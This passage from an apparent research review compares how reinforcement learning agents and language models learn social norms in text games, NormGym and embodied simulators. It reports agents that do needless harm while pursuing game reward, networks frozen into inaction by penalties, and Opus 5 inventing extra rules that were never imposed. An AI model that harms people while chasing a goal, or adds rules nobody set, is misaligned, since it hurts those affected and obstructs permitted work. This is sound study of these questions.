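where λ is a constant. If Delphi gives a 90% probability that "stab the guard" is bad in this situation, the pair has a tenth of its usual weight in training. The generator still sees the command, but has little reason to imitate it. Researchers call this distillation, because the small model absorbs the judgements of the large one. Unlike the RoBERTa filter, Delphi scored each command together with its situation, so in principle it could distinguish entering an empty room from entering an occupied one.

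The results after the usual reinforcement learning are below. The harmfulness scores include harm to the agent itself and don't account for severity, so they can't be compared with the immorality scores above.

| Agent | Harmfulness | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, no norm signal | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| CALM with the classifier filter | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same filter, with GALAD's training data but no distillation | 2.16 | 3.62% |
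| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with a filter that uses true labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

GALAD did better than the classifier filter on both measures. Harm per percentage point completed fell from 0.44 to 0.33, which is the reported 25% reduction, while harm per episode fell by 15%. The third row suggests that most of the improvement came from distillation, since the additional transcripts on their own made the filtered agent more harmful. The last row shows that true labels could still correct many errors even after 1.7 million judgements.

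The researchers also added the two older methods to GALAD, using a smaller version of Delphi. A filter made almost no difference to harm (1.33). A reward penalty raised harm to 1.53 and reduced completion from 3.76% to 2.45%. They attribute this to the penalty forcing the agent to pursue two goals at once and adding noise to its training. In both studies, a penalty based on a language model's judgements produced more harm than a filter based on the same kind of judgement.

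### Learning norms from a children's comic

The filter did not always perform best. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) took its norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The characters' names therefore label each behavior as bad or good, and an earlier study had used the strip to fine-tune language models into a classifier. That classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text that it had not trained on.

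The agents played three small worlds in TextWorld, a toolkit for building text games. They chose from a list of valid commands, so no language model had to propose any. This makes the baseline, which learned from the task reward alone, close to an agent trained from scratch. The other agents were hybrids because the classifier scored their actions. Two multiplied the task reward by a score from the classifier. A third used policy shaping, which multiplied the policy's preference for each action by a score from the classifier.

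In the first world, a child gets ready for a team game and has optional chances to help or annoy teammates. The baseline learned to ignore these optional actions, while two of the three hybrids spent about 40% of their actions on them. In the second, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter. The baseline took the violent route. The agents with a modified reward almost always took the peaceful one, and the agent with policy shaping took it more than half the time.

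The order reversed in the third world, where a post office clerk earns a reward for stamping forms and loses some of it by stopping to help a customer or colleague. The agents with a modified reward hardly ever helped, because their formula multiplies the task reward, so a kind act that earns no task reward earns nothing extra. The agent with policy shaping took two to six times as many helpful actions as the others, but collected only about 40% of the highest task score.

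Only the superhero world tests a norm in the sense used here. In the other two, the researchers counted as "normative" any available action that was not part of the shortest solution and did not ruin the task, so an agent could do well on that measure by taking harmless but unnecessary actions.

The classifier was also sensitive to wording. To avoid choosing the words themselves, the researchers asked crowd workers to write a sentence for each action and kept three versions. In the superhero world, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the versions but mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third. Averaged over the versions, the classifier gave "shoot robbers" a better balance of scores than "go south". It had evidently learned little about either action from its training data, a comic about polite children.

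### A story as the only demonstration

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) replaced the moral classifier with a single short story about how to do the task. In one game, the player wakes up and has to get to work, and the story describes someone who eats breakfast and takes a shower before leaving.

Language tools first turn the story into a set of three-part facts, such as (you, drink, coffee). While the agent plays, a pretrained language model extracts facts of the same kind from the game's text. Whenever a new fact about the game matches one from the story, the agent receives a bonus on top of the game's reward. It gets another bonus for discovering new parts of the game. The order of events in the story doesn't matter, and a detail that doesn't exist in the game earns no bonus.

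In three games about everyday routines, agents with and without a story won equally often (in 95% to 100% of 20 test runs). The agent with the story took longer, averaging 16.3 steps instead of 7.3 in the game about getting to work, because it did the things people usually do on the way. It also earned 3.9 of 4 possible points for common sense, compared with 0.4 for the agent without one. Human judgements are better evidence, because the agent with the story had trained on those same points as a bonus. When people compared transcripts from the two agents, 64% thought the agent with the story showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms, 9% preferred the agent without one, and the rest saw no difference.

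Stories that ChatGPT wrote from only the opening scene also worked. Its story for a game about buying clothes mentioned a shop directory that was not in the game, but the agent still learned to try the clothes on before paying.

Peng and colleagues use one story per game as the norm sample, and they contrast this with an earlier method that needed dozens. The story describes the reward, but the agent still has to learn by trial and error how to earn it. Because the method only adds bonuses, it can encourage taking a shower but cannot forbid theft. It also follows whatever the story contains. With stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a tramp, 58% to 73% of readers could tell which character the agent was playing.

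### How many norm labels had the models already used?

An agent that needs no labels from the game may have used a great many from elsewhere. Here is what each study drew on:

| Study | Norm evidence from outside the game | Norm evidence for the game itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Everyday scenarios with moral labels (number not reported) | Labels used to set one threshold |
| Ammanabrolu and colleagues | 1.7 million moral judgements | None |
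| Al Nahian and colleagues | Text from a comic strip (number not reported) | None |
| Peng and colleagues | None | One story per game |

The scenarios in the first row are one of five sources for the 1.7 million judgements in the second, so there must be fewer than 1.7 million scenarios. The table also leaves out everything the models learned about right and wrong in pretraining, which none of the studies counted.

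For comparison, the Jiminy Cricket agent with true labels and a penalty received a label for each action in up to 15,000 steps from each starting point. With five starting points in each of 25 games, that is at most about 1.9 million labels, or eight times as many if the step limit applies separately to each of the eight copies of the game that ran in parallel. Most of those labels marked an action as fine. At about three severity points per 100 actions, a run of 15,000 steps would include at most about 450 penalties.

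Going by these numbers, which are pieced together from two studies, moral knowledge from outside seems not to have reduced the total number of labels by much, if at all. Its advantage was that the labels could be reused. In a 26th game, the agent with the penalty would need up to 75,000 new labels, while GALAD would need none. This holds only if the new game has the same norms as the old judgements, so a classifier trained on everyday morality would not help with an invented rule like those Li and colleagues use.

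None of the four studies varied the number of norm labels, so there are no learning curves from which to read n*. They show how much existing moral knowledge increases compliance, but they can't show how many game labels would have produced the same increase.

### What changed in 2025

Later work includes a comparison with an agent whose actions a language model chooses directly. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of options. Their reinforcement learning agent first trained for points alone. At test time, they mixed its action probabilities with those of classifiers for particular kinds of wrongdoing:

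π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_classifier(a),

where α = 0 leaves the agent alone and α = 1 hands over control to the classifiers. The classifiers had trained on labelled choices from other games in the benchmark and were 89% accurate on average.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning for points alone | 29.7 | 162 |
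| The same, with a moral filter during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Reinforcement learning for points, with α = 0.5 at test time | 15.6 | 100 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, prompted to play | 12.8 | 104 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, with an added ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 |
| Choices based on true labels | 13.1 | 82 |

The language-model agents received no norm samples, and they played and behaved about as well as agents acting at random. They used LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models. Filtering during training, which follows the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, looks like the best compromise in the table. It removed about a third of the violations and kept 93% of the points. The figures for α = 0.5 and for true labels average over agents that each targeted only one kind of wrongdoing, so they understate how much each agent reduced the kind it targeted. For example,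 an agent steered only against killing reduced killing from 162 to 101 at α = 0.5 and to 50 at α = 1. But with the classifiers in full control, the agents scored no more points than random play.

This is a direct comparison on the same games, but it again includes no agent trained from scratch. The reinforcement learning agent used a pretrained language model to encode its options, and the classifiers were fine-tuned language models.

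Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, learned the norm from demonstrations instead of using a ready-made classifier. Their method learns a reward and constraints together from examples of good and bad behaviour, and the bad examples provide much the same kind of evidence as sanctions. In a small navigation game, the method led to fewer violations after the danger zones had moved, and a compact language model fine-tuned with the learned constraints produced none.

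The larger change is that language models can now play the Infocom games themselves. *Persona Dynamics* (April 2025) still described off-the-shelf language models as unsuitable for Jiminy Cricket, because the games accept only a few of the commands a model might type. It used a separate command generator instead. A few months later, *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) let leading models type their own commands in the same 25 games, with the same moral labels and no training on the games. Each model had 500 steps and could return to any earlier point.

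GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the games' milestones without hints and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. Its total harm was 17.2 without hints and 21.8 with them. The 2021 baseline's total was 3.13, but that agent had only 100 actions per episode. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. By that measure, GPT-5 without hints did 3.4 points of harm per 100 steps. When the 2021 agents started from the beginning of the games, the baseline did 3.5 points per episode and the agent with the classifier filter did 2.1. The two studies may not count the same kinds of harm, and GPT-5 saw far more of each game. Even so, GPT-5, a much better language model but with no norm feedback, did about as much harm per step as the baseline, which had no norm signal.

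Some of this harm is needed to progress, since even the expert walkthroughs accumulate 22.8 points from start to finish. But much of it was unnecessary. When the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro continue without hints from 500 to 800 steps, its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, while its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Grok 4 and o3 both reached about 31% progress, but Grok 4's harm was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7.

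The prompt told the models to finish the game and did not mention morality, so the experiment measured whether they would follow a norm unprompted, in a fictional world where players are expected to loot and fight. Ammanabrolu and colleagues' crowd workers disagreed with a third of the labels even in context. The results therefore don't show that the models are unaware that theft is bad. Phan and colleagues did not test whether one sentence asking the models to avoid harm would have changed their behaviour, although that would be the easiest norm sample to provide.

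## Which agent learns faster when the norm is arbitrary?

A language model trained on text about theft does not have to learn from a game that theft is wrong, so such a game is a poor test of how quickly it learns a norm. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the fifty invented norms of NormGym, and they tested language-model agents and agents trained from scratch in the same episodes. This is the most direct comparison so far, although the two kinds of agent received different information and very different amounts of practice.

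### How NormGym works

A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café or a bank, drawn as a small grid. Five to nine other agents run their own errands there. On each turn the newcomer moves one cell or waits. It must complete two goals in order, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. Everyone belongs to one of three groups, which wear orange, green or blue, because some norms depend on the group.

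One hidden norm applies to everybody. The fifty norms fall into four families:

| Family | Norms | What permission depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | The cell an agent enters | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | The agent's own timing, direction or history | Agents may move only on odd-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Places in a queue | The queue starts one step to the left, then runs straight back from the counter |
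| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a shared resource | Orange leaves by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls arbitrary norms "silly rules", meaning rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare.

The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal. It loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

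A language model first spends 200 steps in the café. Simple planning programs control the other agents, and all but one obey the norm. The exception ignores it so that the model has violations to observe. After every step, the model writes down what it believes the norm is. Its last belief then stays fixed for six test episodes of up to 100 steps each, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. Over fifty norms, that makes 150 episodes of each kind.

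The shortest route in each test breaks the norm. For example, if the bottom door is forbidden, the newcomer's seat is close to that door.

### One norm, turn by turn

Take the norm "move two turns, wait one". An agent may move on turn t only if it stayed still on at least one of the two turns before. With m = 1 for a turn on which it moved and m = 0 for a turn on which it did not, the condition is

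w = 1 if mₜ₋₁ · mₜ₋₂ = 0, or if the agent waits on turn t.

An agent that knows this norm loses little by obeying it. Suppose the newcomer has ten cells to cross. If it walks straight there, every move from the third onwards is a violation, and it loses 160 points for the eight violations. If it pauses after every second move, it needs four extra turns and loses 0.4 points.

Finding out which norm applies is harder. Suppose the newcomer moves on turns 1, 2 and 3, and a red X appears on turn 3. That fits "move two turns, wait one", but it also fits another of the fifty norms, which forbids moving on turns divisible by three. To tell them apart by its own actions, the newcomer has to make a move that one of the two norms forbids, and so risk losing another 20 points. It could also watch a neighbour. If the neighbour moves on turn 6 and no X appears, the newcomer can rule out the norm about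 multiples of three without risking any points.

A newcomer to the café can gather plenty of evidence of this kind by watching. With six to ten agents present, 200 steps contain at most 1,200 to 2,000 transitions, each visibly sanctioned or not. By the Occam bound, about 70 independent labelled cases are enough for an agent that considers all fifty norms equally likely. Transitions in a café are far from independent, and the newcomer does not have the list of fifty, but lack of evidence is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

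### Scores after 200 steps and after a million

The agents trained from scratch were deep Q-networks. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each norm, for one million steps in the café, using two designs. One processes the map with convolutional layers, which pick up spatial patterns, and the other uses only fully connected layers.

| Agent | Steps of practice per norm | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, café |
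|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 200 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 200 | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 200 | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Q-network, convolutional | 1,000,000 | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
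| Q-network, fully connected | 1,000,000 | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |

Task success here gives half credit for completing one of the two goals.

The three frontier models did better than the networks while taking 1/5,000 as many environment steps. For any target between 12.7% and 55.3% joint success, Opus 5 needed at most 200 steps, while the networks had not reached it after a million. Its advantage in steps at those targets is therefore at least 5,000-fold. The data don't set an upper bound, because the networks might never have reached those targets. Neither the models nor the networks reached 90%.

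The four small language models, by contrast, did worse in the café than networks that started from random weights, even though all four had been pretrained on vast amounts of human writing. Pretraining alone was evidently not enough. But the small models mostly failed before the norm became relevant. Llama-3.2-11B completed only 3% of its goals, so its joint success would still have been low however well it understood the norm. Ministral-3-8B is more informative because it completed half its goals but had only 5 clean episodes out of 150.

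The averages also hide large differences between the families:

| Family | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Q-network, convolutional | Q-network, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 0% |

On access norms, the convolutional Q-network beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. These norms suit a Q-network because it only has to learn that entering certain cells lowers its reward. But what it learns is tied to the map, and its joint success on these norms fell to 8.3% in new layouts. Opus 5 scored 69.4% in both the original and new layouts. It carried a sentence about the norm from one layout to the next, and a sentence about the left door, for example, still applies in any layout that has one.

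Li and colleagues trained each network only once per norm. Reinforcement learning often gives different results from different random starts, so the gap between the two designs (19 clean episodes against 12) may be due to luck. The gap between either design and Opus 5 is much too large to be due to luck.

### Why the networks stood still

The networks could do the task. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, task success in the café was 100.0% for the fully connected design and 98.3% for the convolutional one. With the penalties, success fell to 10.7% and 16.0%. The networks then waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of test episodes they waited on every step.

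The reward terms help explain this. A trip that completes both goals with one violation earns 20 − 20 = 0 points, minus 0.1 for each step. Waiting for the same number of steps earns the same, and a trip with two violations earns 20 points less. Moving earns more than waiting only once the network has found, by trial and error, a route with no violations. Under "move two turns, wait one", an agent that picks at random among its five actions breaks the norm on about half its steps (0.8³, ignoring moves into walls). It therefore gets strong evidence against moving long before it discovers the pattern.

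An access norm is easier to follow, since most steps are permitted and a trip may contain only one violation. This fits the results with penalties, where the networks completed 39% and 56% of their goals under access norms but none in the café under procedure and coordination norms.

Li and colleagues tried to get the networks to move by adding a reward of 6 points for each step closer to the goal and a penalty of 6 for each step away. The networks moved more, but they also broke the norm more often. Task success rose to 39.0% and 54.7%, while joint success hardly changed for the fully connected design (8.7%) and fell to 7.3% for the convolutional one.

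The networks' small joint success was mostly accidental. Even networks trained without penalties completed 6.7% and 8.7% of episodes without a violation, because they did not always take the shortest route. A million steps of training with penalties added only 1.3 and 4.0 percentage points, or two and six episodes out of 150, so the networks learned very little about the norms from the penalties.

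The language models have no equivalent baseline because Li and colleagues did not test them without the 200 steps in the café. It is therefore unclear how much of Opus 5's 55.3% came from general caution.

### What the language models knew that the networks didn't

Each language model received prompts stating that a social norm might apply, that breaking it would lose the agent 20 points, that a red cross marked whoever had broken it, and that shirt colours stood for social groups. The model also received the information that the first phase was for inferring the norm, and in the test phase it received an instruction to apply what it had learned. A network received none of this and had to discover from its rewards that there was a norm to learn. The 20-point penalty differed from the penalty for a collision only in its size and in a marker in the input.

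The language models also had access to the previous ten steps, and their prompt gave the current turn number. The network's input included only its own previous displacement and the other agents' previous positions. The norm "move two turns, wait one" depends on whether the agent moved two turns ago, which this input did not include. The network therefore could not have learned the norm as stated, though it could have obeyed it by pausing after every move.

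For norms about odd and even turns, the network had to rely on the fraction of the episode that remained, because it wasn't given the turn number. Training episodes lasted 200 steps, so each step reduced this fraction by 0.005. The tests lasted 100 steps, so if the fraction was computed the same way, each step reduced it by 0.01, and whatever the network had learned about odd and even turns would no longer have applied.

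In other respects, the task was easier for the networks. Their input included the exact shortest-path distance to the goal, and a filter removed moves into walls when they chose their best action. The language models had to work out a route from an image and a list of coordinates.

The norms were also less strange to a language model than to a network trained from scratch. Real café queues don't zigzag two steps at a time, but the language model's training text describes people joining a queue at the back and waiting for the person in front. The model only has to learn where the queue bends, while the network also has to learn what a queue is.

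### Inference or obedience?

When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm at the start, its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. Having to infer the norm therefore lowered its success by 46.7 points, and the remaining 9.3 points were failures to apply a norm it knew. A planner with the norm built in scored 100%, so every episode was solvable.

They ran this control only for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0% on procedure norms might be a failure of inference or of timing.

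As another control, fifty people each played under two of 25 randomly chosen norms, using the same interface. Li and colleagues counted only the best performance among the four or so participants on each norm, and joint success was 88.0%. This shows that a person can learn most of these norms from 200 steps, but it doesn't show how well people do on average, so the 33-point difference from Opus 5 is not a fair measure of the gap between people and the model.

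The distinction between knowing a norm and wanting to follow it also helps explain how the networks learned. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. GPT-5.6 Sol lacked only the evidence, since stating a norm was enough to make it comply. The networks had a strong motive, but it stopped them from collecting evidence about the norm.

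### Learning from one's own sanctions and from other people's

The language models wrote down a belief at every step, so Li and colleagues could follow what the models learned. They had GPT-5.6 Sol score each belief from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm. Thirty people checked a sample of 300 scores, agreeing with about 70% and disagreeing with about 14%.

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised. A budget of 2,000 steps might therefore have added little. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after another agent broke it, and almost not at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol became convinced at step 40 that it had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups when moving. Over the next 56 steps,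 other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none was penalised. The model gave up the belief only at step 96, after it was penalised itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

The set-up may have caused some of this asymmetry. Li and colleagues describe a lasting record of observed violations, but their prompts show that it held only the newcomer's own violations, up to five. The prompt also stated the newcomer's own violation in words, while other agents' violations appeared only as a red cross in the image for one step. A model that overlooked the cross, or did not mention it in its reasoning, could not learn from that violation later.

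Models also invented rules. Of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the true norm and another 29% repeated the instructions. The model correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but then added a special exit route and several areas to keep out of. Most of these invented rules only caused a detour, which may be why Opus 5 still had the highest joint success.

A deep Q-network depends even more on its own violations. Other agents' sanctions were part of its input but did not affect its reward, and a Q-network learns only to predict its own reward. Other agents trained from scratch have overcome this limitation of the algorithm. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent has a second network, a classifier that learns from every sanction in the community to predict what the group would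 punish. The agent receives a small reward for punishing what the classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses reward for punishing anything else.

The experiments used two simulated games in which everyone does better if the group agrees on one of several ways to cooperate. In one, agents replant berry bushes, and berries of each colour grow faster the more bushes of that colour there are. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and collected more reward. They sometimes settled on blue, a colour no agent preferred, because the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early.

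In the other game, the researchers also trained the classifier on only the sanctions the agent itself had witnessed. These groups did better than groups without a classifier but worse than groups that learned from all sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that having fewer samples made the learned norm noisier. Other agents' sanctions can therefore help an agent trained from scratch, but it needs a great many of them. The classifiers trained for 50 million steps before the researchers froze them.

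### A silly rule as extra practice

In a related experiment, a useless norm helped agents learn a useful one. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained groups of agents from scratch in a world with 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. After a delay of 100 steps, the poison cut the reward for each berry from 4 points to 1. With this delay, agents without any norm never learned which berry to avoid.

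In a second condition, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could gain 15 points by punishing it, while the offender lost 35. These groups became good at punishing offenders before they learned to avoid the berry. In a third condition, a harmless berry was also taboo. Early in training, these agents broke more taboos and received more punishment than the groups with one taboo. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and were better at avoiding poison.

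The taboo on harmless berries gave the agents more violations to practise on. Recognising, aiming at and punishing an offender takes the same skill under both taboos, so sanctions for one norm helped the agents learn the other. The group's total reward benefited only in the middle of training, since punishing agents for eating harmless berries is wasteful. Nobody compared these agents with language models. The environment also marked the offenders, so the agents, unlike a NormGym newcomer, did not have to work out the norm's content.

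### Does practice on other norms help a language model?

If a network can learn something about one norm from sanctions for another, a language model might learn how to learn norms in general by practicing on many of them. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that scored 0% on joint success before training. They fine-tuned it on 33 of the norms, separately for each family, and tested it on the other 17. After training, the model still had its usual 200 steps to learn each new norm.

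They compared four training exercises:

| Exercise | Score on the exercise, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the true norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action that makes progress | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Both choosing and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

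The model learned the exercises well and also did well on held-out norms, but little of this carried over to the café, where its best result was 7 clean episodes out of 51 (13.7%). Watching others still barely changed its beliefs.

That training used many norm samples. Each run made 200 updates on 64 situations, with four answers to each, so the model received 51,200 graded answers per family. The result is about as good as the convolutional network's 12.7%, even though the language model was tested on norms it had never seen and the network had trained on the norms in its test. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but nobody has tested this.

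### Imitation can look like learning

An agent that copies everything the others do will also obey their norms. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always leaving by the same door. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on two norms about forbidden doors, where the other agents paused after every move, and in one case it interpreted the pauses as a rule about giving way.

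*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports much more copying. In the experiment, a newcomer joins a group of language models that discuss exam questions. The group has a hidden norm about style, for example that every answer must contain a star emoji or end with the invented word "klomble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." This is less informative than a red cross, because an answer has many features and any of them could be the reason for the reply.

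A newcomer agent that only remembered the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the group's norms, even when it ran on a frontier model. It did better with an added component that rewrote its answers to fit the group's. But when individual members also had their own habits, agents that followed the norm better also copied more of those habits. One agent concluded that every answer needed the group's symbol, but also a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were only individual members' habits.

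Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and introduced wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying used up space the newcomer needed for its answer. Accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the rewriting component. Children in comparable experiments copy less when copying has a downside.

Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Li and colleagues tested a stronger model, and only on norms it had already mastered. Wynn and colleagues mostly used smaller models and asked them to rewrite text in the style of examples, which encourages copying.

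They found that with one model, the newcomer began its answers with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm. Both words are meaningless, and the two rules are otherwise identical. Inventing a norm stops a model from recalling it, but one invented norm may still be far easier for the model than another.

### Other games with invented rules

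Two further tests include both kinds of agent, although their hidden rules are about how a game works and do not forbid anything. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used ten video games made of coloured squares, in which players have to discover what kills them and how to win. With ten lives per game, a deep Q-network completed no levels. An agent based on Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 language model, completed at most one of the four levels in any game and none in seven of the ten games.

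A third agent solved all ten games within the same ten lives. It keeps twenty candidate sets of rules, written as short programs, and raises the probability of those that predict what it sees. It then seeks out collisions whose outcomes the candidates predict differently. Its designers gave it the language in which the games are written, which is a very large head start. With that prior, it learned from experience in fewer than a million steps and without a large language model.

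It did use a language model to interpret advice. After a message from a human player, its median number of attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25, while the Llama agent did not improve significantly with the same advice. When a message wrongly described the green squares as dangerous, the agent avoided them for its first three lives.

The other test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. It scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), which is close to a measure of sample efficiency. At first, reinforcement learning was ahead. The best AI system on the preview games, a convolutional network trained this way, scored 12.58% (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026), while frontier language models scored 0% (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). On the full benchmark in March 2026,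 frontier language models still scored below 1%.

That lead did not last. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026 with a set-up that lets the model keep notes. The preview and the later tests used different games, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the choice of games does not explain a rise from below 1% within six months.

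Memory accounts for part of the change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the model could retain its earlier reasoning and compress older material. In one game, it went from never passing the first level to solving all six. The same model's 44.0% in NormGym may therefore reflect its short memory there as much as its ability to learn a norm. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra.

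## In embodied simulators, how much instruction or correction do language-model agents need?

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm in NormGym, its joint success rose to about 91%. Embodied simulators show whether a stated rule works as well for an agent that has a simulated body and a camera and must recognise from an image when the rule applies. The studies below mainly show how much instruction or correction a language-model agent needs. Most include no agent trained from scratch, and only a few compare the language-model agent with another kind of learner.

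### One stated rule

NormAct contains 550 scenes, fifty for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the planner receives a first-person image, a copy with the objects numbered, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions. It replies with a sequence of actions and has at most three rounds to finish. Zhao and colleagues checked that the goal in every scene can be reached while respecting the norm.

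Three planners (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) attempted every scene three times, once with only the goal, once with the broad category cue and once with the specific rule.

| Cue | Compliance, all three planners | Joint success, all three planners | Compliance, Gemini 3 Pro | Joint success, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category | 43.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
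| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.5% compliance and 46.1% joint success with the specific rule, as calculated by subtraction. With no cue, the three planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, and in 779 of 1,650 trials they reached it while breaking the norm.

If a stated rule counts as one norm sample, the top and bottom rows are the first two points of a learning curve, and one sample cut the violation rate from 75% to 36%. The planners received no second sample, so the experiment can't show how many samples they would need to get below 10%.

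The effect of the rule varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Compliance, no cue | Compliance, specific rule | Joint success, no cue | Joint success, specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to someone | 38.0% | 97.0% | 38.0% | 97.0% |
| Stay out of a private room | 0.7% | 71.3% | 0.7% | 47.3% |
| Return a shared mop | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Wash used dishes | 0% | 42.7% | 0% | 36.7% |
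| Avoid interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 92.7% | 56.0% | 42.7% |
| Use the crosswalk | 37.3% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 29.3% |

The private-room scenario is the closest to the cleaning robot's norm. A friend asks the planner to help find a ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The planner can help without going in by telling the friend where the ball is. When the rule was stated, the planner stayed out of the bedroom in 71.3% of trials, but in about a third of those it didn't help the friend.

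In one scenario, the planner is lost and needs to ask for directions, and the scene includes people in conversation and someone standing alone. Giving planners a rule against interrupting made them comply more often, but it reduced joint success, which requires both complying and asking for directions. With the rule, planners complied without asking for directions in half of all trials.

In the mop and dishes tasks, the obligation arises after the main goal is met. A trial ends as soon as the planner judges its task complete, which may be why no planner returned the mop or washed the bowl without a cue. In the road task, by contrast, stating the rule made almost no difference. The planners almost certainly knew what a crosswalk is for, so their main difficulty was probably turning the rule into a route.

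Zhao and colleagues also had a language model label the cause of each failure. As the cue became more specific, failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of trials, while failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A person who checked 120 labels agreed with 81% of them, so these figures are approximate.

### Why a description of the scene helped more than a list of norms

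A planner may break a norm because it doesn't know the norm or because it doesn't notice that the norm applies. To find out which kind of information was missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of cue:

| Cue | Goal achieved | Compliance | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Description of the relevant evidence | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
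| Cue from a trained generator | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The database holds more than 150,000 norms for particular situations. A search program used the task, the location and the visible objects to select five norms for the planner. A person wrote the evidence description without stating the rule, noting, for example, that some people were already talking while someone else nearby seemed available.

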